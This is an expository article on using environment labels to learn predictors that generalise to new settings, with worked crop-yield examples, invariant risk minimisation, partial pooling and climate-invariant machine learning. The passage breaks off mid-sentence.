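# Using environment labels to learn predictors that hold in new settings

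## What environment labels record and why pooled training wastes them

Predictive models usually rely on the assumption that later cases will follow the same probability distribution as the training data. Real data often break this assumption. For example, hospitals use different scanners, harvests come from different regions and years, and photographs from different countries show the same animals against different scenery. Researchers call predicting well after such a change out-of-distribution generalisation. One family of methods attempts this by using a record of where each example came from, which ordinary training discards.

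An environment is a data-collection setting within which the joint distribution of the inputs X and the target Y stays fixed. An environment label, also called a domain label, records which environment an example came from. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives two typical cases: data from ten countries, with the country known for every data point, and economic data cut into blocks of consecutive dates. In *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026), the environments are hospitals, which differ in their imaging protocols while the underlying pathology plays the same role in each.

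An environment label identifies the group an example belongs to, but not what sets that group apart. The method in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses only the grouping of the data into blocks, so the analyst need not know how the environments arose or which variables changed between them. But one label may stand for several differences at once. The American standards institute NIST published a collection of handwritten digits from two groups of writers, and according to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025), the two groups also differed in the method used to cut single digits out of their forms. If a classifier did worse on one group, an analyst could not tell from the label alone whether the handwriting or the cutting was the cause.

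### Cows, camels and shuffled data

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration. The task is to tell pictures of cows from pictures of camels, when most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels stand in deserts. A neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, but it will then fail on a clear picture of a cow on a beach. Now suppose the pictures come from two countries, and green pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one and 90% from the other. The link between cows and pasture is strong in both countries, but its strength differs, which is evidence that the background is a poor thing to rely on, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same.

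Shuffling the countries' pictures together destroys this evidence. If each country supplies the same number of cow pictures, 85% of the cows in the merged collection are on grass, and any two random halves of it will each show about 85%, so the proportion looks fixed. The merged pictures can't reveal whether the proportion is 85% in both countries or 80% in one and 90% in the other, and they give no reason to expect 30% in a third.

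The NIST digits illustrate why dataset builders have good reason to shuffle their data, and what information is lost when they do. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) recounts that the original training set came from 2,000 Census Bureau employees, and the original test set, which was substantially harder, from 500 high school students. The makers of MNIST wanted the training and test sets to resemble each other, so they put digits from both groups into each. As a result, the benchmark could not be used to test whether a classifier trained on employees' digits can read students' digits. Mixing the groups also obscured how unevenly the errors are distributed. Of the 10,000 official test digits, 4,999 come from 48 employees, and Yadav and Bottou observe that these very clean images contribute little to the total error. To recover the writer of each digit, they had to reconstruct the lost processing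 steps and match the images to their NIST originals.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested how well a wildlife classifier works in new locations. They trained it on pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing animals, at ten locations in the American Southwest. They then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and at nine new locations. The error was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably does not explain the gap. The background does not explain all of it either, because when they cropped the pictures to the animal, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still more than twice that at familiar ones. Lighting and camera type also differ between locations, and the location label covers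 all of these differences together.

### What pooled training minimises

Pooled training minimises average error over all environments together and ignores the labels. It also goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Write the risk of a predictor f in environment e, meaning its expected loss there, as

Rᵉ(f) = E[ℓ(f(Xᵉ), Yᵉ)],

where the loss ℓ scores a single prediction against the true value. If environment e supplies a share πₑ of the examples, pooled training with plenty of data looks for the f that minimises

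Σₑ πₑ Rᵉ(f).

The environments enter this sum only through their shares of the data. A relation that holds everywhere and one that holds only on average count equally, as long as both lower the total. Sometimes pooling is unavoidable. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) assumes that the labels are missing, since clinical datasets often lack reliable metadata, so training can use only the mixture.

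In the merged collection, 15% of the cows are not on grass, but these exceptions often fail to correct the error. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) hypothesises that a large network quickly learns a simple pattern that covers most of the training examples, then memorises the minority that contradict it. The network would then reach zero training error without learning anything from the exceptions that carries over to a new cow on a new beach.

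### Causes, interventions and the worst case

Saying which relations should survive a change of environment requires some account of how the data arise. A structural equation model supplies one. It gives each variable an equation of the form

Xᵢ ← fᵢ(Pa(Xᵢ), Nᵢ),

in which Nᵢ is independent random noise and Pa(Xᵢ) are the causal parents of Xᵢ, the variables that directly determine it. The arrow marks a direction: changing a parent changes Xᵢ, but setting Xᵢ by hand leaves its parents alone.

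An intervention replaces one or more of these equations and leaves the others as they were. Arjovsky and colleagues treat every environment as the outcome of some intervention on a common model. This yields a simple guarantee. If no intervention touches the equation of Y, and if no hidden variable influences both Y and its parents, then

P(Yᵉ | Pa(Y)) is the same in every environment e,

since that distribution depends only on the function and the noise in Y's own equation. The relation between the parents and the target is then a stable relation, the same in every environment considered. Bühlmann calls the proof trivial and traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. The qualification about parents matters, though: Peters and colleagues point out that indirect causes, or an incomplete set of direct ones, may not give a stable relation at all.

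What should a predictor aim at when the next environment is unknown? A common answer is to minimise the worst-case risk,

max Rᵉ(f), taken over all environments e that might occur, seen or unseen.

The difficulty is deciding which environments "might occur". Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that the objective becomes impossible if the set is broad enough to contain environments with arbitrary labels, while a set that is too narrow can miss the change that matters. Another reasonable target, besides the worst case, is an average over environments. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* minimises the average gap across environments between the best predictor for each environment and a single predictor that does not use the environment label.

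### A crop model with three climates

A small invented example makes the cost of pooling exact. Someone wants to predict the yield Y of a field from its soil moisture X1 and from its greenness late in the season, X2. All variables are measured from their averages, so no constant terms appear:

X1 has variance v
Y = X1 + noise
X2 = c·Y + noise

The two noises are independent, and each has variance 1. Moisture is the causal parent of yield, and greenness is an effect of yield. An unrecorded feature of the climate sets c. In some climates a heavy crop stays green for longer, which makes c positive; in others it ripens early and turns yellow, which makes c negative. Half the training data come from climate A (v = 1, c = 1) and half from climate B (v = 4, c = 2). The predictor will have to work in climate C (v = 1, c = −1).

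Pooled least squares needs only the averages of the squares and products over A and B. These are 2.5 for X1², 4.5 for X1·X2, 12 for X2², 2.5 for X1·Y and 6 for X2·Y. The weights w1 and w2 solve

2.5·w1 + 4.5·w2 = 2.5
4.5·w1 + 12·w2 = 6

which gives w1 = 4/13, about 0.31, and w2 = 5/13, about 0.38. So pooled training puts more weight on the effect of the yield than on its cause. The mean squared errors are as follows.

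| Climate | v | c | Pooled predictor | Soil moisture alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| B (training) | 4 | 2 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| A and B together | – | – | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| C (new) | 1 | −1 | 3.22 | 1.00 |

On the training climates, the pooled predictor has less than half the error of the simple rule "yield equals moisture". In C, its error is higher than the 2.00 that would result from guessing the average yield there for every field. More data would not help, because these figures already assume unlimited data. Changing the shares of A and B would not help either, because the least-squares weight on greenness is positive for any mixture of the two.

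This setup follows an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, in which the noise level changes between environments and the coefficient stays the same. Least squares relies even more on the effect in that example. With noise variances of 10 and 20 in the two training environments, it assigns weights of 0.91 and 0.95 to the effect and 0.09 and 0.05 to the cause.

The labels A and B would have revealed the problem. Greenness rises by 1 for each unit of yield in A and by 2 in B, but the merged data give a slope of 1.71, which describes neither climate. The slope of yield on moisture is 1 in A, in B and in the merged data. An analyst who keeps the labels can therefore see that the greenness relation differs between climates and the moisture relation does not, without measuring or guessing the feature of the climate that sets c. The analyst can then fit each climate separately or drop greenness.

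The warning depends on c having changed between the training climates. If c had been 1 in both, least squares on the two inputs would have given weights of 0.50 and 0.50 in each, greenness would have looked like a stable input, and the error in C would have been 3.50. Zhao makes the general point that if every training environment has the same shortcut, no one can tell from the data that it is unstable. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method that looks for stable relations, also needs the shortcut to vary between training environments, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) acknowledges.

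Is dropping greenness the right response? That depends on which climates might occur. For weights w1 and w2, the error in a climate with values v and c is

v·(1 − w1 − c·w2)² + (1 − c·w2)² + w2².

If c can take any value, every predictor with a nonzero w2 has an unlimited worst-case error. With w2 = 0, the error is v·(1 − w1)² + 1. If v is also unlimited, only w1 = 1 keeps the worst-case error finite, so the best predictor uses soil moisture alone. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version for linear models: the causal function is the only worst-case optimum when the interventions produce unlimited variation in every direction of the inputs.

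When changes are bounded, the pooled predictor can be the better choice. At v = 1, it is more accurate than soil moisture alone for every c between about 0.55 and 3.85, so a grower with good reason to expect only climates in that range would lose accuracy by discarding greenness. This gain depends on the range being right. Christiansen and colleagues show that a predictor tuned to one set of interventions can do worse than the causal function when the real changes fall outside that set.

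### New environments with and without data

In the example so far, no data from climate C are available before predictions are needed there. This problem is called domain generalisation, in which several training environments are available but the target environment stays unseen until the predictor is in use. In domain adaptation, some data from the target environment are also available, often inputs without their target values. Researchers don't use these terms consistently. For example, Beery and colleagues call recognition at new camera locations domain adaptation, although they trained on no pictures from those locations.

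The difference is large in the crop model. Suppose we have moisture and greenness readings from C, but no yields. Because X2 = c·(X1 + noise) + noise, the slope of greenness on moisture equals c, which we estimate from these readings as −1. If the rest of the model holds, the best weights for C are 0.50 on moisture and −0.50 on greenness, with an error of 0.50, half the error from using moisture alone. Greenness is useful again because its relation to yield in C is now known.

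The choice of weights depends heavily on the condition "if the rest of the model holds". If the moisture effect in C had flipped sign, so that Y = −X1 + noise, while c had stayed at 1, moisture and greenness would have the same joint distribution as before, with the same slope of −1. The correct weights, however, would be −0.50 and 0.50, and the weights chosen above would give an error of 6.50. Readings without yields cannot separate the two cases, however many there are, but a few fields in C with measured yields would usually be enough.

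## Deciding whether to fit, drop or re-express a relation that changes

In the crop model, the relation between yield and greenness, which is an effect of yield, changed from one climate to the next. The relation between a target and one of its causes can change too. An analyst who finds a changing relation can fit it separately in each environment, drop the input, or re-express the input so that the relation stops changing. The best choice depends mostly on what the analyst knows about the environment where the predictor will be used.

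### A cause whose effect changes sign

A second invented example has a cause of this kind. The yield Y of a field depends on its nutrients N and on the temperature T of the season:

Y = N + H·T + noise

Nutrients, temperature and noise are independent, each with variance 1 and measured relative to its average in each climate. H is the unrecorded water supply. It is +1 in a cool, wet climate, where a warm season helps the crop, and −1 in a hot, dry climate, where a warm season harms it. The cool, wet climate supplies 80% of the data and the hot, dry climate supplies the other 20%.

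Pooled least squares gives nutrients their correct weight of 1 and gives temperature the average of H, which is 0.8·1 + 0.2·(−1) = 0.6. Its mean squared error is the noise variance plus the average squared mistake in the temperature slope:

1 + 0.8·(1 − 0.6)² + 0.2·(−1 − 0.6)² = 1.64.

| Temperature slope | Cool, wet | Hot, dry | 80/20 pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled (0.6 in both) | 1.16 | 3.56 | 1.64 |
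| Fitted separately (+1 and −1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Temperature dropped (0 in both) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Taken from the other climate | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The pooled slope is wrong in both climates, but the error is larger for the smaller group. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, a review of methods that adapt a model to its circumstances, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) list this among the standard failures of a single global fit, because the dominant group pulls the fit towards itself. They also point out that when the groups are of similar size, the fit represents an average case that doesn't exist. With a 50/50 pool, the temperature slope here would be 0, and an analyst might conclude that temperature has no effect on yield.

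Fitting each climate separately removes the problem without measuring water. Within one climate H is constant, so H·T is a fixed multiple of T, and least squares can estimate that multiple from temperatures and yields. The environment label stands in for the hidden cause. *Latent Causal Invariant Model* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020) builds the same idea into a model for image classification. In its example, people photograph cats and dogs, and each photographer tends to go out at a certain time and in certain weather, so one person's dogs tend to stand on grass and another's cats on snow. The model contains a variable for whatever differs between photographers, with one fixed value for each. The learner never observes this variable and needs only an index of who took each picture.

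Temperature is a cause of yield in this example, whereas greenness was an effect. Both have a relation to yield that differs between climates, so a changing relation does not by itself show that an input is non-causal. The guarantee that causal parents give a stable relation assumed that nothing alters the target's own equation, and a change in H alters it. Nutrients alone predict yield with the same slope of 1 and the same error of 2.00 in both climates, so a stable relation can leave out an important cause.

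### Reversals in real vegetation

Temperature does seem to have opposite effects on plants in different places. In *Climate‐Driven Variability and Trends in Plant Productivity Over Recent Decades*, O'Sullivan, Smith and colleagues (2020) regressed yearly estimates of plant productivity (the carbon plants fix by photosynthesis) for 1982 to 2016 on temperature, precipitation and solar radiation. They fitted a separate regression for each cell of a global grid, so location served as the environment label. The temperature slope was positive across Eurasia and North America and negative in the tropics and southern latitudes.

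Nobody can observe productivity directly on a global scale, so the team compared three model-based products. All three gave a similar map of positive and negative temperature slopes. In vegetated land north of 30°N, however, the slope was statistically significant over 65% of the area in one product, 61% in another and only 35% in the third. The products also share the same climate data, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among three independent measurements would be. Each regression included precipitation as a separate term, not multiplied by temperature, so the regressions could not show whether rainfall alters the temperature slope.

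Experiments can show more directly what temperature itself does. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *World‐wide impacts of climate change and nitrogen deposition on vegetation structure*, combined field experiments from 81 shrubland sites that compared treated plots with untreated ones nearby. Of these sites, 29 included artificial warming. Among seven vegetation measures, biomass above ground was the most sensitive to warming. They also cite earlier studies in which warming promoted shrub growth in cold places, such as the subarctic and mountains, and note that a shortage of water or nutrients may reduce or cancel this benefit elsewhere. The benefit would then shrink or disappear in some settings, but it would not change sign. In their own data, shrublands at extremely arid sites were highly sensitive to the treatments, but many of the measures showed no link between sensitivity and the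 water available at a site.

### When the hidden cause varies within an environment

A separate fit for each label works perfectly in the example because the water supply never varies within a climate. Suppose instead that the cool, wet climate has a dry year (H = −1) one year in ten, and that the hot, dry climate has a wet year equally often. Each slope then equals the average of H in its climate, 0.8 or −0.8, and the error rises from 1.00 to 1.36. That is still much better than dropping temperature. But in the cool climate, the error averages 1.04 in wet years and 4.24 in dry ones. If wet and dry years were equally common in both climates, both slopes would be 0 and the label would be useless.

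In general, if H has mean h and variance s² within an environment and does not depend on temperature there, the best slope is h and the error is 1 + s². A model can use the label to account for the hidden cause's average effect in each environment, but not for its variation around that average.

*Precipitation Mediates the Response of Carbon Cycle to Rising Temperature* reports a possible example of a relation that changes with rainfall. On land north of 30°N, from 1982 to 2009, a satellite index of greenness rose by 0.016 for each extra degree in the growing season. The rise was 0.019 in wet years and 0.013 in dry ones. A model with a single slope would average over this difference. But the uncertainties are 0.005 and 0.003 respectively, so the gap of 0.006 could be partly or wholly chance.

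Sometimes the measured inputs contain information about the hidden cause. If every season warmer than average is dry and every cooler one is wet, then H·T is always negative, and its size is the distance of the temperature from its average. Yield therefore falls as temperature moves away from the average in either direction. A straight line fitted to this climate would have a slope of 0 if warm and cool seasons mirror each other, but a curve would recover the full effect. So when a model fits poorly within one environment, it may be better to try a more flexible model before seeking finer labels. The problem is harder when a hidden cause affects both an input and the target, because the fitted slope then combines the input's effect with the hidden cause's.

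A label can also go out of date. *Emerging negative impact of warming on summer carbon uptake in northern ecosystems* compares two periods for the land north of 50°N. The correlation between summer greenness and summer temperature fell from 0.82 in the earlier period to 0.08 in the later one. Someone who fitted a slope to the earlier data under the label "north of 50°N" would have had little reason to trust it in the later period. Although the sites were the same, they had effectively become a different environment.

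### Predicting in an environment already seen

If the predictor will be used only in environments that supplied training data, and their hidden causes have not changed, the label can serve as an input. Adding an indicator for the climate to a linear regression lets average yield differ between climates but leaves one temperature slope for both. In the example, that slope would stay at 0.6 and the error at 1.64. The regression also needs the product of the indicator and temperature, which gives each climate its own slope. Nutrients have the same effect everywhere, so they need no such product, and leaving it out lets the data from both climates contribute to one nutrient slope.

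Separate slopes cost accuracy when some environments have few examples. Partial pooling is a compromise between separate fits and one shared fit. Yao and colleagues trace it to mixed-effects models, in which each group's coefficient is a population average plus a deviation of its own. For the temperature slope in environment e,

slopeₑ = β + uₑ,

where β is the average slope over all environments and the deviations uₑ have mean 0 and variance τ². If n fields from environment e give a slope estimate b with error variance 1/n, the partially pooled estimate is

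k·b + (1 − k)·β, with k = τ² / (τ² + 1/n).

With many fields, k is close to 1 and the environment's own data decide the slope. With few, the estimate moves towards the average.

We can calculate the gain by extending the example to many climates, 80% with H = +1 and 20% with H = −1, so β = 0.6 and τ² = 0.64. We also assume that the analyst knows the effect of nutrients and that the squared temperatures of the n fields average exactly 1. The expected errors, averaged over climates, are as follows.

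| Fields per climate | Separate slopes | One shared slope | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.64 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 1.15 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 1.64 | 1.02 |

Partial pooling is at least as good as either alternative on average, but it can be less accurate for a rare type of climate. With five fields per climate, a hot, dry climate has an expected error of 1.26 under partial pooling and 1.20 with a separate slope, because the many wet climates pull its estimate away from its true slope. The analyst also has to estimate β and τ² from the environments, and two climates provide very little information about how slopes vary across climates.

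Information about each environment can correct the pull. In a varying-coefficient model, which Yao and colleagues also review, the slope is a smooth function f(c) of some measured context c. If the wet climate has 800 mm of rain a year and a slope of +1, and the dry one has 200 mm and a slope of −1, a straight line between them predicts a slope of 0 at 500 mm. A label that only names each climate doesn't allow this prediction. But a straight line fits any two points exactly, so the analyst would need data from more climates to find out whether rainfall really determines the slope.

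### Predicting in a new environment

A new environment has no fitted slope. The worst response is to guess which known environment it matches and use the wrong slope. In the table above, using the other climate's slope gives an error of 5.00, compared with 2.00 for ignoring temperature.

A few examples with known targets greatly reduce that risk. Suppose the analyst knows that H is +1 or −1, that the noise is normally distributed, and that the nutrient effect is 1. Subtracting nutrients from yield leaves H·T + noise, and the analyst picks the value of H that fits better. With a single field one unit from the average temperature, the choice is wrong about 16% of the time. With five such fields, it is wrong about 1.3% of the time, and the expected error in the new climate is 1.05. Partial pooling with five fields gave an expected error of 1.15 because it ignored that only two slopes are possible.

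In their review, Yao and colleagues place large pretrained models in the same family. When a user puts worked examples in a language model's prompt, the model uses them as context to adapt its predictions. They prove that this implicit adaptation is equivalent to explicitly adjusting parameters, since both amount to the same penalised regression on features that combine the input with the context. The proof assumes squared loss, a linear final layer and fixed features, so it describes a simplified model and doesn't guarantee that a real language model will identify a new environment correctly.

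Examples without targets give only indirect evidence about H in the temperature example. Deviations of nutrients and temperature from their averages look identical in the two climates, so they can't be used to infer H. The average temperature does differ, so an analyst could take a hot place to be a dry one. This would fail if the new place were hot and well watered, because the true slope would be +1, the analyst would use −1, and the error would be 5.00.

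Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, set out conditions under which inputs alone are enough, even though the target's own mechanism has changed. They consider a target with a limited number of classes and split its conditional distribution in two:

P(Yᵉ = y | Xᵉ = x) = ρ_y(x, ψᵉ(x)).

The function ρ_y is the same in every environment, so the learner can estimate it from training data. The function ψᵉ differs between environments but does not involve the target, so the learner can estimate it from inputs collected in the new environment. X may be a subset of the available inputs. This is called partial invariance because only part of the relation has to stay the same.

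Their main construction uses an effect of the target whose mechanism is stable. An invented farming case shows the arithmetic. Harvests are either good or poor, and temperature affects the chance of a good one differently in each climate. At a given temperature, fields have on average 6 tonnes of straw left after a good harvest and 2 after a poor one, in every climate. An inspector in a new climate has no harvest records but finds an average of 3 tonnes in fields at that temperature. If p is the share of good harvests there, then

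6p + 2(1 − p) = 3,

so p = 0.25. The figures 6 and 2 come from the training climates and the 3 from the new one. If straw averaged the same after good and poor harvests, the equation would have no unique solution. With three classes of harvest, the construction needs a second stable effect that responds to the classes in a different way.

Goddard and Xiang report that their method consistently outperformed the alternatives they tried, both on simulated data and on measurements from a light tunnel, an optical apparatus in which experimenters can intervene on chosen variables. But the method depends on a demanding assumption. The straw calculation requires the mechanism of the effect to stay the same while the harvest mechanism changes, whereas using the unlabelled readings in the crop model required the reverse. The analyst needs some reason beyond the inputs, such as knowledge of how straw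 grows, to believe that a particular mechanism is stable.

With no data from the new environment, the only choice left is whether to use the changing input. Dropping temperature gives an error of 2.00 whether H is +1 or −1, and every other fixed slope does worse in one of the two cases, so dropping it minimizes the worst-case error. The best choice for the average error depends on how common each kind of climate will be. If a share q of new climates is hot and dry, the pooled slope of 0.6 has an expected error of 1.16 + 2.4q, which is below 2.00 when q is less than 0.35. A seed company that sells mostly in wet regions might therefore reasonably keep temperature, while a relief agency that must not fail in dry regions should probably drop it.

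### Rewriting inputs so that the relation stops changing

Dropping temperature discards useful information. If someone measured the water supply, the analyst could replace temperature with the product H·T. Yield would then rise by 1 for each unit of the new input in both climates, and one pooled regression would reach an error of 1.00 without environment labels. The regression would also work in a new climate if someone measured water there too.

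*Increased water use efficiency leads to decreased precipitation sensitivity of tree growth* reports that high temperatures reduced the growth of modern trees when precipitation was low and increased it otherwise. A model that includes the product of temperature and precipitation therefore fits these trees better than one with a single temperature slope.

The dryness of the air may explain other reversals. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting vegetation productivity responses in arid and humid zones to recent changes*, found that a widening gap between day and night temperatures in summer raised plant productivity in humid zones and lowered it in arid ones. They attribute much of the contrast to vapour pressure deficit, the difference between the moisture air can hold and the moisture it contains, which daytime warming increased more in arid zones. A research summary from the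 Xishuangbanna Tropical Botanical Garden in China (XTBG, 2025) describes an attempt to separate the effects of temperature and vapour pressure deficit. Vapour pressure deficit consistently reduced productivity, while temperature generally increased it once the researchers had isolated it from other factors. This suggests that part of the change in the temperature relation was due to dryness. However, the researchers separated the two effects with a statistical model of observational data, not an experiment that changed one while holding the other fixed.

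The most thorough test of rewritten inputs comes from climate modelling. Global climate models divide the atmosphere into cells too coarse to contain individual storms, so they need a rule for how small-scale processes heat and moisten each cell. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to predict this heating and moistening from the coarse state of the air. The training data came from detailed simulations with surface temperatures 4 °C below a reference climate, and the main test used simulations 4 °C above it. In the simplest setting, an ocean covers the whole planet.

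The difficulty differs somewhat from the hidden water supply. Warm air can hold far more vapour than cold air, so a network trained in the cold simulation meets humidity values in the warm one that it has never seen. The team rewrote three inputs with known physics:

- They divided specific humidity, the amount of vapour in the air, by the most that air at that temperature can hold. The result, relative humidity, has a similar range in every climate.
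- They converted temperature into the buoyancy of a rising plume of air, which relates more directly to storm formation.
- They scaled latent heat flux, the energy that evaporation carries upwards, by how far the air near the surface is from saturation.

The table gives mean squared errors, in W²/m⁴, for models trained only on the cold ocean planet. "Regularised" means the network also used dropout and batch normalisation, two standard techniques against overfitting.

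| Model | Cold ocean planet | Warm ocean planet | Cold planet with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Linear regression, rewritten inputs | 295 | 671 | 245 |
| Neural network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Neural network, rewritten inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Neural network, rewritten inputs, regularised | 198 | 483 | 224 |

The two unregularised networks performed equally well in the cold climate. In the warm climate, the network with original inputs had about five times the error of the one with rewritten inputs, and did much worse than plain linear regression. Further training in the cold climate increased its error in the warm climate, whereas the network with rewritten inputs mostly kept improving there. Rewriting the inputs brought the cold-trained network's error most of the way down to 362, the error of a network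 trained directly on the warm climate.

Beucler and colleagues also describe how to look for such rewritings. The analyst proposes one from physical knowledge and checks that the distribution of the new input barely changes between climates. The analyst then compares two models that are quick to train, one with the original input and one with the rewritten version, and trains the slower, full model only if the rewriting helps the quick one in the target climate. Matching distributions are necessary in this procedure but not sufficient, because two inputs can each keep the same distribution while their joint distribution changes. The order of the trials also matters. Rewriting temperature alone seemed to hurt, because the much larger shift in humidity remained, but it helped once the team had dealt with humidity.

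This procedure needs some data from a second climate, at least to choose between candidate rewritings. The team ranked theirs by how well they transferred from the cold climate to the reference climate and kept the warm climate as a separate check. This makes the warm-climate result more convincing than if they had tuned on it.

The scaling of latent heat flux works less well over land, where evaporation doesn't follow the same physical law. A network trained on the warm ocean planet and tested on the warm planet with continents had an error of 1,241 with rewritten inputs and 1,354 with the original ones, while linear regression had 507. So inputs that are stable when temperature changes are not necessarily stable when geography changes. All these figures come from comparing predictions with stored simulation output, so they do not show how a climate model would behave if it used the network's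 predictions at every step.

Rewriting inputs can help even when every relevant environment is available for training. Beucler and colleagues trained networks on the cold and warm ocean planets together, with varying amounts of data. Networks with rewritten inputs had lower error in about 95% of the comparisons, and their results varied less with which training data were sampled.

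## Choosing the environments, and inferring them when labels are missing

The crop examples came with suitable environment labels, but with real data the analyst has to choose them. A farm's records might give the region, the year, the soil type and the grade of the harvested grain, each of which divides the fields differently. Some divisions show which relations are unstable, while others make every relation look stable or make a real cause look unstable.

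### What makes a label useful

To help find stable relations, a label needs three properties:

- The target's own mechanism is the same for every value of the label.
- The label is neither the target itself nor an effect of the target.
- The unstable relations differ between values of the label.

Climate A of the crop model shows how each can fail. In this climate, yield equals soil moisture plus noise, and greenness equals yield plus noise. Moisture and both noise terms have variance 1.

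Suppose half the fields received a fertiliser that adds 1 to the yield at any level of moisture. If the analyst uses fertiliser as the label, fields with the same moisture yield 1 more in one group than in the other, so the relation between moisture and yield looks unstable. Treating fertiliser as an input fixes this. The method of Peters and colleagues stays valid when the analyst splits the data on a cause of the target, as long as that cause is also an input. The climate label in the temperature example has the same problem, because the hidden water supply changed the effect of temperature on yield, though the label was still ideal for fitting each climate separately.

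Splitting on the target itself does more damage. Suppose the noise follows a standard normal distribution. In fields with exactly average moisture (X1 = 0), yield is pure noise, so its average is 0. If fields with Y above 0 go in one environment and fields with Y below 0 go in the other, the expected yield at X1 = 0 becomes +0.80 in the first and −0.80 in the second, because the positive half of a standard normal distribution has an average of √(2/π), or about 0.80. Moisture, the true cause, then looks unstable because the same moisture level seems to produce different yields in the two environments.

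Splitting on an effect of the target is a milder version of the same mistake. If the analyst divides the fields by whether greenness is above or below 0, the expected yields at X1 = 0 are +0.56 and −0.56. This can happen by accident. If doctors send severe cases to one hospital, the hospital is partly an effect of severity, so it is a poor label for a model that predicts severity. Peters and colleagues recommend splitting on a variable that the target cannot have influenced, for example because it came earlier in time.

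A random split does no harm, but it doesn't help. Both halves contain the same mixture, as with the shuffled cow pictures, so nothing looks unstable. Splitting on moisture is only slightly better. In climate A, a regression on moisture and greenness gives each a weight of 0.50 in both the wetter and the drier half, so greenness looks like a stable input. It is therefore better to split on something other than a causal input, and Peters and colleagues expect their method to have more power with such a split.

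### Many small environments or a few large ones

Most labels can be made finer or coarser. For example, an analyst can treat each farm as an environment or merge farms into regions. Peters and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between identifiability and statistical power. With unlimited data, adding environments would never reduce the number of causes their method could identify, and might increase it. Merging environments can reduce that number, but it leaves more examples in each one.

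Suppose four regions have five measured fields each, and two regions have climate A and two have climate B. Greenness rises by 1 per unit of yield in A and by 2 in B. If the analyst compares one A region with one B region, the standard error of the difference between the slopes is about 0.37, assuming the squared yields match their expected averages. Merging the two A regions into one environment and the two B regions into another reduces the standard error to 0.26 and keeps the full difference of 1. But if the analyst merges each A region with a B region, the difference disappears, however many fields there are.

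Merging valid environments can hide differences, but it can't make a stable relation look unstable, since a relation that holds in each environment also holds in their mixture. Keeping many environments separate requires more comparisons, which raises the chance of a false alarm. To correct for this, one of the tests that Peters and colleagues propose divides the significance level by the number of environments. At an overall level of 5%, a difference must therefore be significant at the 2.5% level with two environments and at the 0.25% level with twenty. They suggest leaving environments separate when each has plenty of data, or trying several groupings and adjusting the level again for the extra tests. Some methods, including IRM, also need a minimum number of environments for their guarantees to apply.

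The analyst should choose the grouping without looking at the target. If someone merges farms because their yields look alike, the groups depend partly on chance variation in yield, which is a weaker form of the problem with splitting on the target.

### Region, season and period

Researchers in the physical sciences commonly use region, season and period as environments, and often cannot create environments by experiment. Camps-Valls, Gerhardus and colleagues (2023) note in their review of causal discovery, *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data*, that economic or ethical reasons often rule out such experiments, and they describe science as seeking models that are invariant across space and time. Dividing the data by place and time lets researchers check that invariance directly.

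Location and time labels are also easy to obtain, since most measurements come with coordinates and a date. The target usually cannot influence location or year. A harvest, for example, cannot change where its field is or the year in which it was sown. The harvest date is more open to such influence, because a crop that ripens early is cut early. Regions and periods also differ in many ways at once, so an unstable relation is likely to vary between them.

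Environments that differ in many ways also carry a risk, because the target's mechanism may differ too. If farmers replaced their crop varieties between two decades, the same soil moisture could produce a different yield in each, and using decades as environments would make moisture look like an unstable predictor. The mechanism may also have changed in the northern ecosystems in the previous section, where summer greenness stopped following summer temperature.

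### Why inputs and targets alone are not enough

Sometimes environment labels were never recorded, or were removed to comply with privacy rules. Lin, Zhu and colleagues prove in *ZIN* that it is impossible in general to recover the environments by searching the inputs and targets for hidden groups.

Their counterexample has a binary target and two binary inputs, which we can call shape and colour. In one process, shape causes the target and the target causes colour. In the other, shape and colour swap roles. Each process has two environments of equal size, and the table shows how often each input agrees with the target.

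| Process | Environment | Shape agrees | Colour agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is the cause | 1 | 75% | 80% |
| | 2 | 75% | 90% |
| | Merged | 75% | 85% |
| Colour is the cause | 1 | 80% | 85% |
| | 2 | 70% | 85% |
| | Merged | 75% | 85% |

Both processes produce the same merged data. Shape and colour both agree with the target in 63.75% of cases, only shape in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. No rule for choosing the stable input can therefore be right for both processes without labels. With labels, a learner can identify the stable input, because the cause agrees with the target at the same rate in both environments and the effect does not.

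The general theorem shows that, for any merged distribution of this kind, another process generates exactly the same data but has a different set of stable features, including at least one that was unstable in the original process. So any method that succeeds without labels depends on an additional assumption, even if its designers don't state it.

### Replacing the label with auxiliary information

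Lin and colleagues replace the missing label with auxiliary information Z, such as the time or place of each observation. Z does not have to be a ready-made division into environments. A function ρ(Z) sorts the examples into groups, and the learner chooses that function. Write H(Y | X) for the lowest average log loss (a standard penalty for predicted probabilities) that any predictor of Y from X can reach. The two conditions on Z are then

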